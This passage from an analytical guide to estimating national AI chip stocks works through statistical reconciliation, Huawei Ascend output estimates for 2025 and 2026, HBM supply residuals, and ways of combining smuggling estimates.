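The three supply streams give three estimates of a single number, so the balance simply requires them to be equal. In this invented example, a country's supply of dies implies an output of 1.20 million chips, its memory implies 0.90 million and its packaging capacity implies 1.00 million. The standard errors are 0.18, 0.15 and 0.10 million. If the errors are independent, the least-squares solution is an average that weights each estimate by 1 ÷ σ²:

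reconciled value = (sum of x ÷ σ²) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ σ²)

σ of the reconciled value = 1 ÷ √(sum of 1 ÷ σ²)

Packaging gets 57% of the weight, memory 25% and dies 18%. The reconciled value is 1.01 million chips with a σ of 0.08 million, so the 90% interval runs from about 0.89 to 1.13 million. This interval is a quarter narrower than the one from packaging alone, the most precise of the three streams. Larger networks with more overlapping measurements can gain more. The guide summarizes a paper by Mah, Stanley and Downing in which reconciliation reduced the total error by 42% to 60% in a simulated plant with 61 flows.

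The chi-square statistic measures how far the estimates had to move:

χ² = sum of ((x − reconciled value) ÷ σ)²

Dies contribute 1.1 to χ², memory 0.5 and packaging almost nothing, for a total of 1.7. The test has two degrees of freedom because the analyst used the three estimates to calculate one value. Random errors would push χ² above 5.99 only 5% of the time, but they would produce 1.7 or more about 44% of the time, so the three streams agree.

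The three estimates can agree and still share an error. Each depends on the packaging yield, for example, so an additional 5% error in that yield would move all three up or down together and leave χ² at 1.7. The analyst has to add that error separately, which raises the σ of the reconciled value from 0.08 million to about 0.09 million.

### Finding the stream that is wrong

Suppose the memory-based estimate is only 0.50 million chips and nothing else changes. The reconciled value falls to 0.91 million and χ² rises to 10.9, well above the limit of 5.99. Random errors would produce a χ² that high less than once in 200 trials, so at least one estimate probably has a larger error than its σ indicates.

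To find out which, the analyst can leave out one stream at a time and test the other two. Each test has one degree of freedom, for which the 5% limit is 3.84.

| Stream left out | χ² of the other two | Their reconciled value (million chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | 7.7 | 0.85 |
| Memory | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| Packaging | 8.9 | 0.79 |

Only leaving out memory brings χ² below the limit, so the error is in the memory estimate. *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* (Tamhane and Mah, 1985) describes this procedure and another that avoids repeating the reconciliation. The second method divides each stream's adjustment by the standard error of that adjustment, which for independent estimates of one number is √(σ² of the stream − σ² of the reconciled value). The resulting scores are 3.2 for memory, 1.8 for dies and 1.4 for packaging. With three scores to check, the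 limit that keeps the overall rate of false alarms at 5% is about 2.4, and only memory exceeds it.

With real data, it can be harder to tell which measurement is wrong. Tamhane and Mah give the example of a chemical unit with two inflows and two outflows that fails the overall test, with a χ² of 8.5 against a limit of 7.8. Leaving out either the second or the third flow brings χ² below the limit. The statistics don't show which of the two is wrong, or whether both are, and Tamhane and Mah leave the decision to the process engineer.

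They could narrow it down to two flows only because they had a separate balance for each of three chemicals. With only the total balance, all four flows get exactly the same score. Similarly, an analyst could not tell from the residual of 150,000 chips in the first table whether the opening stock, the imports or the closing stock was wrong. An analyst who had only two supply streams, such as the estimates of 1.20 million from dies and 0.50 million from memory, would see the test fail but could not tell from the data which estimate was more likely to be right.

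A stream may stand out without containing a measurement error. If the meter at a pipe's inlet reads 100 and the one at its outlet reads 95, either meter could be wrong by 5, or the pipe could be leaking 5. Bagajewicz, in *Data Reconciliation and Instrumentation Upgrade*, shows that no statistical test on the flows can distinguish these cases. In the chip example, the analyst may have underestimated what the known suppliers sold, or the chipmaker may have bought memory from a supplier the analyst doesn't know about. At eight stacks per chip, the gap between 0.50 and 1.05 million chips is about 4.4 million stacks of HBM. Finding out where those stacks came from requires customs records, company accounts or informants.

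### Counting what is in storage

Supply and output match only after the analyst has counted the dies and memory in storage. For each component, the balance is:

supply = amount in finished chips + losses + increase in storage

Leaving out the last term can make accurate figures fail the test. If the dies in the original example had implied 1.80 million chips instead of 1.20 million, χ² would have been 17.9. But if a warehouse holds unused dies for 600,000 chips, the estimate of finished chips drops back to 1.20 million and χ² to 1.7. The warehouse count has its own error, which the analyst has to include in the σ for dies.

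Gaps of this size occur in practice. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) forecast that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and nearly half a million of the older 910B, but that Huawei would ship only 805,000 Ascends of all types that year because it lacked HBM. An analyst who assumed that every die ended up in a finished chip would have overestimated output by nearly a factor of two, even with perfect data on wafers and yields.

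A government that had secretly turned 600,000 chips' worth of dies into working chips could claim that the dies were still in storage, and the balance would close. So inspectors need to see the dies, or at least count a random sample of the boxes.

### The memory that four American designers did not use

Epoch AI's database of chip components is a real example of such a balance, and it has a large residual. For each quarter, Epoch AI subtracts the components used by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD from the estimated world supply and records the difference as "Other". In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not attribute about 36% of the HBM supply ($2.65 billion of $7.5 billion) to the four designers. The unattributed share fell to 15% (about $940 million of $6.5 billion) in the next quarter.

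The most likely explanation is a rush of Chinese buying. On December 2, 2024, the US government announced new export controls, which took full effect on December 31. They included the first restrictions on sales of advanced HBM to the whole of China, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in the month between the two dates.

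Epoch AI assumes that most of those stacks held 16 GB each, because the Ascend 910B has 64 GB in four stacks. At $12 to $15 per GB, 7 million stacks cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or between half and two-thirds of the residual. At 24 GB each and the same price per GB, they would have cost $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion, or nearly all of the residual.

The 36% is limited evidence on its own, since about a third of the supply was also unexplained in each of the three earlier quarters. The residual grew much more in dollars, from $1.6–1.8 billion in the third quarter to $2.65 billion in the fourth, because the whole market was growing. The drop afterward is stronger evidence. As soon as the controls took effect, the residual fell by $1.7 billion, roughly the cost of the December shipments.

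Chinese stockpiling could also account for part of the earlier residual. The Manila Times (2024) reported that Huawei, Baidu and others had been buying more Samsung HBM since early 2024, and that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained a total of 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, get the same total but attribute the 6 million stacks outside the December rush to Samsung too.

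### What else a residual can contain

A residual can include purchases by companies the analyst doesn't track. Epoch AI leaves out Meta, Microsoft and Tesla as well as Huawei and Cambricon, so some of the unexplained HBM may have gone into American chips.

Idle capacity is a likely explanation for the residual in packaging but not in memory. The CoWoS supply figure measures capacity, so idle lines add to the residual. The HBM figure comes from sales, so it includes only stacks that someone bought.

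Some of those stacks may be in storage. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's and AMD's balance sheets to estimate how much memory they hold, but has no such figures for the partners that build chips for Google and Amazon. It says this probably makes Google's and Amazon's use of HBM look too low, which would make the residual too high.

The rest is error in the model. On another page about the same database, Epoch AI puts the HBM residual for the last quarter of 2024 at about 38%. The difference of two percentage points equals $150 million, or at least 600,000 stacks. Because the residual is much smaller than the supply, a 5% error in the HBM supply would change the residual by 14% in the last quarter of 2024 and by 35% in the first quarter of 2025.

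Other buyers may have bought chips even when the residual is zero. If the analyst overestimated what the tracked companies used, that error could offset the other buyers' purchases.

### Why annual residuals are more reliable

Many errors in a quarterly residual are timing errors, which cancel when the analyst adds the quarters together. If Epoch AI had assigned $300 million of the four designers' memory to the last quarter of 2024 when they used it in the next, correcting the error would raise the first residual from 36% to 39% and lower the second from 15% to 10%, but the combined residual for the two quarters would not change. Annual totals remove most timing errors, but not this one, because the two quarters are in different years.

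Epoch AI estimates about a 0% chance that the four designers' estimated use of CoWoS exceeded total supply in 2025, and about a 5% chance for HBM, so both annual residuals are probably real. The quarterly residuals are less certain. In the first quarter of 2025, estimated use of CoWoS was so close to supply that it exceeded supply in a meaningful share of the simulations. The HBM figure for the last quarter depends heavily on when Nvidia acquired the memory in its year-end inventory.

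The 5% also gives a rough idea of how uncertain the HBM residual is. The residual for 2025 was about $3.5 billion, a tenth of the supply. If its error is normally distributed and has a 5% chance of taking it below zero, the standard deviation is about $2.1 billion, and the 90% interval runs from zero to $7 billion. An inspector could be fairly confident that somebody else bought HBM in 2025, but would have very little idea how much.

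A quarterly figure should have a larger relative error than an annual one. If σ is 10% of the quarter's supply, the $2.65 billion residual in late 2024 is 3.5σ, too large to be noise. The $940 million residual in early 2025 is only about 1.4σ, which could easily be chance.

### Turning missing memory into a ceiling on chips

An analyst who doesn't know what became of the missing memory can still calculate the largest number of chips it could have gone into:

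ceiling = stacks ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield

The Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the 7 million from December 2024 would be enough for 875,000 chips before any losses. Grunewald and Akula assume that 70% of packaged Chinese chips work, which lowers the ceiling to about 610,000. At ChinaTalk's value of 0.77 H100e per 910C, that is about 470,000 H100e, or a quarter of its estimate for the stock inside China. The same stacks would be enough for twice as many 910Bs, which need four each, but a 910B has half as many logic dies, so the ceiling on computing power would hardly change.

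Losses affect the total just as much. Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which assumes that no packages fail. At a packaging yield of 70%, the same stacks would be enough for 1.1 million.

If only the value of the missing memory is known, the analyst first has to divide it by the price of a stack to estimate the number of stacks. At $12 to $15 per GB, a 16 GB stack costs $192 to $240. The whole residual of $2.65 billion would buy 11 to 14 million stacks, enough for 1.4 to 1.7 million 910Cs before losses. That is about as many stacks as Patel and colleagues think China obtained in total, including those it bought in other quarters. Unless their figure is too low, much of the residual must have come from something other than Chinese purchases.

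A cautious ceiling starts from the top of the residual's range. For the first quarter of 2025, with σ again at 10% of supply, the top of the 90% interval is about $2 billion of memory, enough for 1.0 to 1.3 million 910Cs before losses. That is more chips than in the whole December rush, even though the quarter's residual was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

These ceilings hold only if the analyst knows about all the memory. Customs data on HBM can miss large amounts. According to Grunewald and Akula, Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors in late 2024 and early 2025, so that Chinese buyers could import the processors legally and remove the memory. A residual calculated from Samsung's sales would include those stacks, because Samsung was paid for them regardless of how they were declared for shipping.

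The memory in Huawei's newest chips is harder to explain. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer, although no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. According to a report summarized in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), Huawei has also told some customers to find their own memory, and smugglers are bringing HBM into China through Hong Kong and inside decoy processors. If customers supply the memory, Huawei's own purchases no longer limit how many chips it can sell. An estimate based on the 13 million stacks that China is known to have bought could therefore set the ceiling on chip numbers too low.

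## A worked case: Huawei's output of AI chips

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips, but its accounts do not show how many it makes. Analysts have to estimate the number from the dies and memory the company can obtain. Their figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000, partly because they do not all count the same chips.

### What the 2025 figures count

Huawei's main AI chips in 2025 were the Ascend 910B, which has one logic die and four stacks of HBM, and the 910C, which has two dies and eight stacks. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast the output of both. Epoch AI compares their forecast with figures from the brokerage Bernstein, the news agency Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department. In the last column of the table, a 910B counts as 0.35 H100e and a 910C as 0.77, the averages in Epoch AI's data.

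| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 556,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 392,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given | 231,000 (910C only) |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 | 70,000 to 154,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

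Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Taken literally, that would probably give a count close to zero, not 200,000, because the Chinese memory maker CXMT had shipped very little HBM by September 2025. It is more plausible that the department left out only the chips with TSMC dies. About 600,000 such chips would have needed at most 1.5 million TSMC dies, allowing for packaging losses, and Huawei had nearly twice that many. Scope could therefore account for the whole gap between 200,000 and 805,000, but this is unconfirmed. Patel and colleagues think the 200,000 figure is simply wrong.

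Even if the department's figure is correct for what it covers, it is the wrong one for estimating a national stock, because an Ascend chip in a Chinese data center counts toward the stock whether TSMC or SMIC made its dies. The department's narrower figure would matter for an agreement that froze production at Chinese plants.

Bloomberg's figure is also low partly because it leaves out the 910B. Adding 152,000 to 350,000 of those chips brings the total to between 450,000 and 650,000.

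A real disagreement remains about the 910C. Bloomberg and Bernstein put its output at 300,000 to 350,000, and Patel and colleagues at about twice that. This affects estimates of computing power more than the total chip count. Bernstein's total is only 13% below that of Patel and colleagues, but it implies about 30% less computing power.

Epoch AI prefers the higher figure because Patel and colleagues published far more detail, while the other estimates are known only from press reports. That is a fair reason, but a detailed model can still rest on a wrong input. Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, is probably too narrow, because Bernstein's figures, a serious competing estimate, fall well below it.

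Analysts agree more closely about 2024. Three of the four estimates that Epoch AI cites for the 910B are between 400,000 and 450,000 chips, and the fourth, from the Financial Times, is 200,000. Epoch AI's total, which includes about 50,000 early 910Cs, is 450,000 chips. This is equivalent to 180,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 130,000 to 240,000 H100e.

### The dies that came from TSMC

Many of these chips contain dies that Huawei was not supposed to have. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around American export controls in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. Analysts knew about the purchases early but underestimated them. In autumn 2024, SemiAnalysis described them as thousands of wafers, a low volume compared with the tens of thousands that SMIC had processed for Huawei. A year later, Patel and colleagues, writing for the same firm, put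 the total at more than 2.9 million dies.

The dollar figure is consistent with the later estimate. Assuming a wafer cost $10,000, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers. At 77 of Huawei's large dies per wafer, those wafers would hold 3.85 million dies, of which about 2.9 million would work if the yield was 75%.

With a stock of that size, Huawei could ship chips without relying on dies from Chinese plants. On the figures from Patel and colleagues, the Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025 contain about 2 million dies. If 80% of packages work, Huawei needed about 2.5 million dies to make them. The TSMC dies alone would have been enough, so the number of finished chips is almost no help in estimating how many dies SMIC made. Even an inspector with a perfect record of SMIC's output could not have used it to estimate how many chips Huawei made, because the record would not have included the TSMC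 dies.

Unused dies probably piled up in 2025 because memory was short. SMIC's forecast output alone was enough for nearly 1.5 million chips, though by another figure from Patel and colleagues, there were only enough dies for 1.175 million. With shipments of 805,000 chips, dies for about 370,000 to 700,000 more would have gone into storage.

### Building up 2026 from memory

Memory is the scarce component, so Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the number of chips that each source of memory could support. Huawei's new chip, the Ascend 950, comes in a version with HBM (the 950DT) and a version with slower memory (the 950PR). The H100e figures in each row follow from Epoch AI's chip specifications.

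| Source of memory | Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **880,000** |

The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This is weaker support than it seems, because the largest row in the table comes from a press report of Huawei's plans too.

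The stockpile row starts from the 13 million foreign stacks that China bought. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei and that 80% of packages work. It then subtracts the memory in the 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, which comes to 6.08 million stacks:

910Cs still possible = (stacks × Huawei's share × packaging yield − stacks in finished chips) ÷ 8

(13 million × 0.8 × 0.8 − 6.08 million) ÷ 8 = 280,000

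The result is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to the inputs. The stockpile would support only 150,000 more chips if the packaging yield was 70%, but 410,000 if it was 90%. Changing Huawei's share by the same amount has the same effect.

The subtraction also makes the 2026 estimate depend on the disputed 2025 figure. If Bernstein is right about 2025, Huawei used less memory that year and could make about 175,000 more 910Cs in 2026. That would add about 135,000 H100e, almost exactly the amount by which Bernstein's figures lower the 2025 estimate. The errors for the two years are therefore negatively correlated, and the stock at the end of 2026 hardly depends on which 2025 figure is right. This holds as long as memory, not dies, limits production and Huawei uses up the stockpile in 2026, as Epoch AI assumes.

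The remaining 150,000 910Cs depend on HBM smuggled in 2025. Two distributors of Samsung memory allegedly took part, and both publish their monthly revenue. Epoch AI treats revenue above their usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, converts it into gigabytes at $15 each, and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. Working backward at an 80% packaging yield, 150,000 chips correspond to about $450 million of excess revenue. Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative, and the assumed price is an obvious weakness. According to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times more than usual. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would cover only 50,000 chips. The method could also undercount chips because it misses HBM from other sellers. Stan reports that some Huawei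 customers now have to find their own memory, and their purchases may not appear in these two distributors' accounts.

### How much HBM China makes

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips from Chinese-made HBM is similar, but it implies fewer stacks because a 950DT needs only four. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, whose output is a tenth of CXMT's. At a packaging yield of 80%, CXMT would then need to make about 1.4 million stacks for Huawei to produce the 240,000 chips.

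Mishandling timing can easily make an estimate of Chinese HBM production much too high. Epoch AI starts from a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Multiplying 30,000 by twelve gives 360,000 wafers. But Epoch AI reads the 30,000 as the rate at the end of the year, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing the chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If capacity grows linearly, those starts total about 100,000 wafers.

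In Epoch AI's model, these two adjustments cut the number of chips from Chinese HBM by a factor of four. Without them, the same wafer forecast would imply about 5.6 million CXMT stacks and almost a million 950DTs, and Huawei's total for 2026 would rise from 1.5 million to 2.2 million. Analysts who agree on CXMT's wafer output could therefore publish totals this far apart if only some of them make the adjustments.

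Even the lower estimate may be too high. Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026) described CXMT as producing small quantities of HBM3E in August. By late October, the company had sent samples to Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months, according to Reuters. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. At 30%, a given number of wafers yields 50% more usable HBM3E than at 20%.

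HBM made in November or December would mostly go into chips finished in 2027. The 950DT could use the older HBM3 instead, but in late November Downing still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume. If Chinese HBM contributed nothing in 2026 and nothing replaced it, Huawei's output would be 1.26 million chips, or about 760,000 H100e.

### What happens when Huawei changes the memory

All the HBM in Epoch AI's estimate, including smuggled HBM, is enough for only 750,000 chips. An analyst who treated that number as a ceiling on Huawei's output would miss half of the chips and more than two-fifths of the computing power, because the 950PR probably uses no HBM.

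Huawei says the 950PR uses its own low-cost type of HBM, but Epoch AI infers from the design that the memory is probably something else. The chip has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory resembles LPDDR, a cheaper kind that CXMT already makes in quantity, though it could be a custom design. The 950PR is meant for the stage at which a model processes its prompt, where slow memory matters less than it does when the model generates its answer.

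In 2025, Patel and colleagues judged slower memory unsuitable for leading language models and forecast that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Their forecast for Chinese-made HBM, measured in chips, was close to Epoch AI's. Most of the difference between the two totals comes from memory that Patel and colleagues had ruled out or expected to run out.

A new ceiling based on LPDDR would be of little use because this ordinary memory also goes into phones and computers. In the second quarter of 2026, CXMT alone earned 10% of the world's revenue from DRAM, the broad category that includes LPDDR.

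The supply of logic dies doesn't set a tight upper limit either. Epoch AI's 1.07 million Ascend 950s need about 2.7 million working dies, including those lost in packaging. At 75 working dies per wafer, the figure from the earlier example, that takes 36,000 wafers a year, or 3,000 a month. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month, so the Ascend 950 would need about 5% of it. That share only ranges from 6% at a die yield of 45% to 4% at a yield of 67%. SMIC could double its production of Ascend dies by moving a small amount of capacity from phone chips.

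An analyst therefore has to calculate a separate ceiling for each chip model and check what memory the model uses whenever the design changes. Taking a new chip apart can quickly identify its memory, but finding out how many of the chips Huawei made is much harder.

### An error budget for 2026

Epoch AI reports that Huawei's output in 2026 would be at most 6% of Nvidia's, even at the extremes of its confidence intervals. The median estimate for Nvidia is 23 million H100e, and 6% of that is about 1.4 million. The upper end for Huawei is probably lower, because the 6% figure may combine a high estimate for Huawei with a low one for Nvidia.

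The next table instead builds an interval from the individual inputs, changing one at a time and keeping the others at Epoch AI's values. The ranges are judgments, meant as rough 90% ranges.

| Input | Central value | Range | Effect on 2026 output (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging yield | 80% | 70% to 90% | −140,000 to +140,000 |
| Smuggled HBM | enough for 230,000 chips | half to double | −80,000 to +160,000 |
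| Stockpiled HBM that reached Huawei | 10.4 million stacks | 9.1 to 11.7 million | −105,000 to +105,000 |
| Output of the 950PR | 750,000 | 500,000 to 900,000 | −125,000 to +75,000 |
| 950DTs with Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 | 60,000 to 360,000 | −90,000 to +60,000 |
| Chip specifications | as published | 5% either way | −44,000 to +44,000 |
| Stock of TSMC dies | 2.9 million | any, if SMIC fills the gap | none |
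| SMIC's die yield | 55% | 45% to 67% | none while SMIC has spare capacity |

If the errors are independent, they combine to about −250,000 and +260,000, which gives an interval of 630,000 to 1.14 million H100e. Smuggled HBM and packaging yield account for about two-thirds of the variance on the upper side. Packaging yield matters so much because it affects the stockpile estimate twice. A lower yield means that Huawei has already used more memory and will get fewer chips from what is left.

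Memory runs out before dies do, so die stock and SMIC's yield have no effect here as long as SMIC made enough of the large dies. The 430,000 910Cs need about 1.1 million large dies, and by the calculation above only about 400,000 TSMC dies were left at the start of 2026. If SMIC had made none, the number of 910Cs would fall to about 160,000 and the total would fall by more than 200,000 H100e.

Uncertainty about chip specifications matters less in 2026 than it did before. Published speeds for versions of the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while those for the 910C range only from 780 to 800. The choice of number format adds a little more uncertainty, because the 910C does not natively support 8-bit floating point (FP8). Epoch AI values the 910C at about 0.8 H100e in the 2026 estimate, based on 16-bit speed, and at 0.77 in its sales data, based on an assumed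 speed for 8-bit integers.

The largest possible correlation is between the errors for smuggled and Chinese-made HBM. If CXMT produces less than expected, Chinese chipmakers have more reason to smuggle, so the two errors would partly cancel. Even so, the interval for one company in one year is about 500,000 H100e wide, which is more than a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate for the entire stock inside China at the end of 2025.

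## Checking an estimate against other estimates and later disclosures

The ranges in the Huawei error budget are judgments, and the calculation can't show whether they are wide enough. An analyst can test them against other estimates or wait for a company to publish the actual number. Other estimates are easier to find, but they often contain the same mistakes.

### When agreement is evidence

Averaging several estimates of one stock follows the same rule as adding up several quarters. If n estimates each have a standard error of σ, and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average is:

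σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

The table gives this error as a percentage of σ.

| Number of estimates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 81% | 92% |
| 3 | 58% | 73% | 89% |
| 10 | 32% | 61% | 85% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 55% | 84% |

The standard error of the average again cannot fall below σ√ρ, which is 55% of σ when the correlation ρ is 0.3. At that correlation, averaging any number of estimates reduces the error no more than averaging about 3.3 (1 ÷ 0.3) independent ones would.

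If the stated errors are right, the average of two estimates is just as precise when they differ as when they match. Agreement helps check the stated errors, but only the part that the estimates don't share. If each estimate has a standard error of σ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the difference between them has a standard error of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). When σ is 20%, that is 28% for independent estimates but only 9% when ρ is 0.9. Two estimates that closely correlated will nearly always look consistent, even if both are far too high.

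It can be hard to tell how closely related two estimates are. Epoch AI compares its packaging figures with those of banks and research firms, and argues that convergence between independently derived estimates increases confidence. It estimates that AMD used 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while JP Morgan estimates 52,000. But JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so an outsider can't tell whether the two estimates share inputs. Disagreement can be just as hard to interpret. Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers for Google's chips in 2025 and JP Morgan estimates 96,000, but JP Morgan's figure covers all of Broadcom's custom chips and may include some made for Meta.

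Comparing two closely related estimates can still expose bookkeeping mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a residual category in its database of chip owners. The mistake had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. Correcting it brought the total into line with Epoch AI's sales database. A 90% interval built from uncertain prices and yields does not account for this kind of error.

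### ChinaTalk's two counts

ChinaTalk's supply count, the one used so far, gives 2.8 million H100e (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million). Its demand count, which starts from the computing that Chinese AI services need, gives nearly the same total. The two analysts worked separately and compared their numbers only at the end. The supply article suggests the match may mean they are on the right track, while the demand article acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

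The demand count has four steps:

1. Serving all users of Chinese AI, from chatbots to recommendation systems and surveillance, would keep 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Chips that serve users are busy 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip runs for four months a year at 80% utilization, or 2,336 hours, so training needs another 128,000 H100e. The total is about 558,000.
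4. Only 20% of all the chips that China has bought are in use at any moment, so the full stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.2, or 2.8 million H100e.

Many of the inputs are guesses. The largest item in the first step, 50,000 H100e for business customers, is based on the assumption that Chinese companies use about 40% as much as American ones. But the last step matters most, because it divides the earlier result by 20%, which multiplies it by five. ChinaTalk bases the 20% on conversations and on the range others propose, and considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. At 10% the stock would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

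With a range that wide, the demand count could hardly have contradicted the supply count. The demand count falls inside the supply count's 90% range at any utilization between about 12% and 31%, which covers more than nine-tenths of the values ChinaTalk considers plausible. The comparison is arguably better evidence about utilization than about the number of chips.

Even on generous assumptions, the second count narrows the range only a little. Suppose 1.9 to 5.6 million is a true 90% interval, and its errors are lognormal and independent of the supply count's. Combining the two counts then gives about 1.9 to 4.0 million H100e. If the 558,000 figure has a standard error of 30%, the range is about 1.9 to 4.2 million. A later ChinaTalk article states that the two counts "converged on roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million", but that range describes only how close the central estimates were.

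The last step also seems to count some idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips that are running at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs. The chips running are the 237,000 from the first step plus an average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing that total by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, which is half the published figure and below the supply count's range.

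Neither version can directly check the stock inside China, because both include computing rented abroad.

### Two routes to the number of smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling are harder to compare because they reuse one another's evidence. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model includes two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up cloud companies as fronts, buy large lots from server makers and send part of them to China.

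CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This is the stock on sale at one time, whereas the 140,000 figure covers a year's smuggling, so their similarity doesn't confirm either estimate. Several sellers may also have listed the same chips, and CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.

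Epoch AI estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so it can be counted at either point.

The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press reports, which allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted or went missing by the end of 2025. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up about nine-tenths of this. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about 25% of diversion is detected but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, a range that by itself changes the estimate by a factor of eight.

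The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the sales of each. Epoch AI then scales up the result because it assumes that only about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these vendors.

The diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The resale estimate has a median of 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines them by averaging random draws from the two distributions, with more weight on diversion, and gets 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million). The combined interval has a higher lower bound than either original interval.

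Averaging has this effect because the simulation pairs the draws at random. A very low draw for diversion is usually paired with an ordinary draw for resale, so the average is seldom very low. Random pairing is right for independent errors, but these errors are probably correlated. Both estimates rely on reporters and prosecutors noticing smuggling, so both will be too low if smugglers hide more than Epoch AI assumes. The estimates also share some evidence, since five cases totaling about 9,000 H100e appear in both, and the billion dollars of resales that the Financial Times reported may include servers from the Supermicro case.

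A mixture instead picks one of the two methods at random for each draw and uses its value without averaging. This suits an analyst who thinks that either method could be right but doesn't know which. The next table compares the results, using lognormal curves fitted to the two intervals and a weight of 60% on diversion. With independent draws, these assumptions give a result very close to the one Epoch AI published.

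| Way of combining | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of independent draws, as published | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Average, ρ = 0.5 | 630,000 | 240,000 to 1.7 million |
| Average, ρ = 1 | 600,000 | 200,000 to 1.9 million |
| Mixture | 590,000 | 190,000 to 1.9 million |

The choice matters most at the low end of the range. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that China received more than 300,000 smuggled H100e. The averaged distribution supports this, since it puts the chance of a lower figure at about 6%, but that chance rises to 16% in the mixture and 20% in the diversion estimate alone. Much of the near-certainty therefore comes from treating the two methods as independent.

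Epoch AI also compares its result with ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI's cumulative median is 23% higher in chips (466,000 against 378,000) but 47% higher in H100e, because it assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest models. Comparing only chip counts would miss half of the disagreement. If assumptions shared by these two studies and CNAS make the correlation between their errors (ρ) as high as 0.7, averaging all three reduces the error by only 11%.

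### What later disclosures showed

A company's own figure is a much better test of an estimate than another estimate is, especially if the company releases it after the estimate is published. For Amazon's Trainium2, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gave an early estimate of 2.5 million chips, which Amazon contradicted in February 2026 with a figure of 1.4 million.

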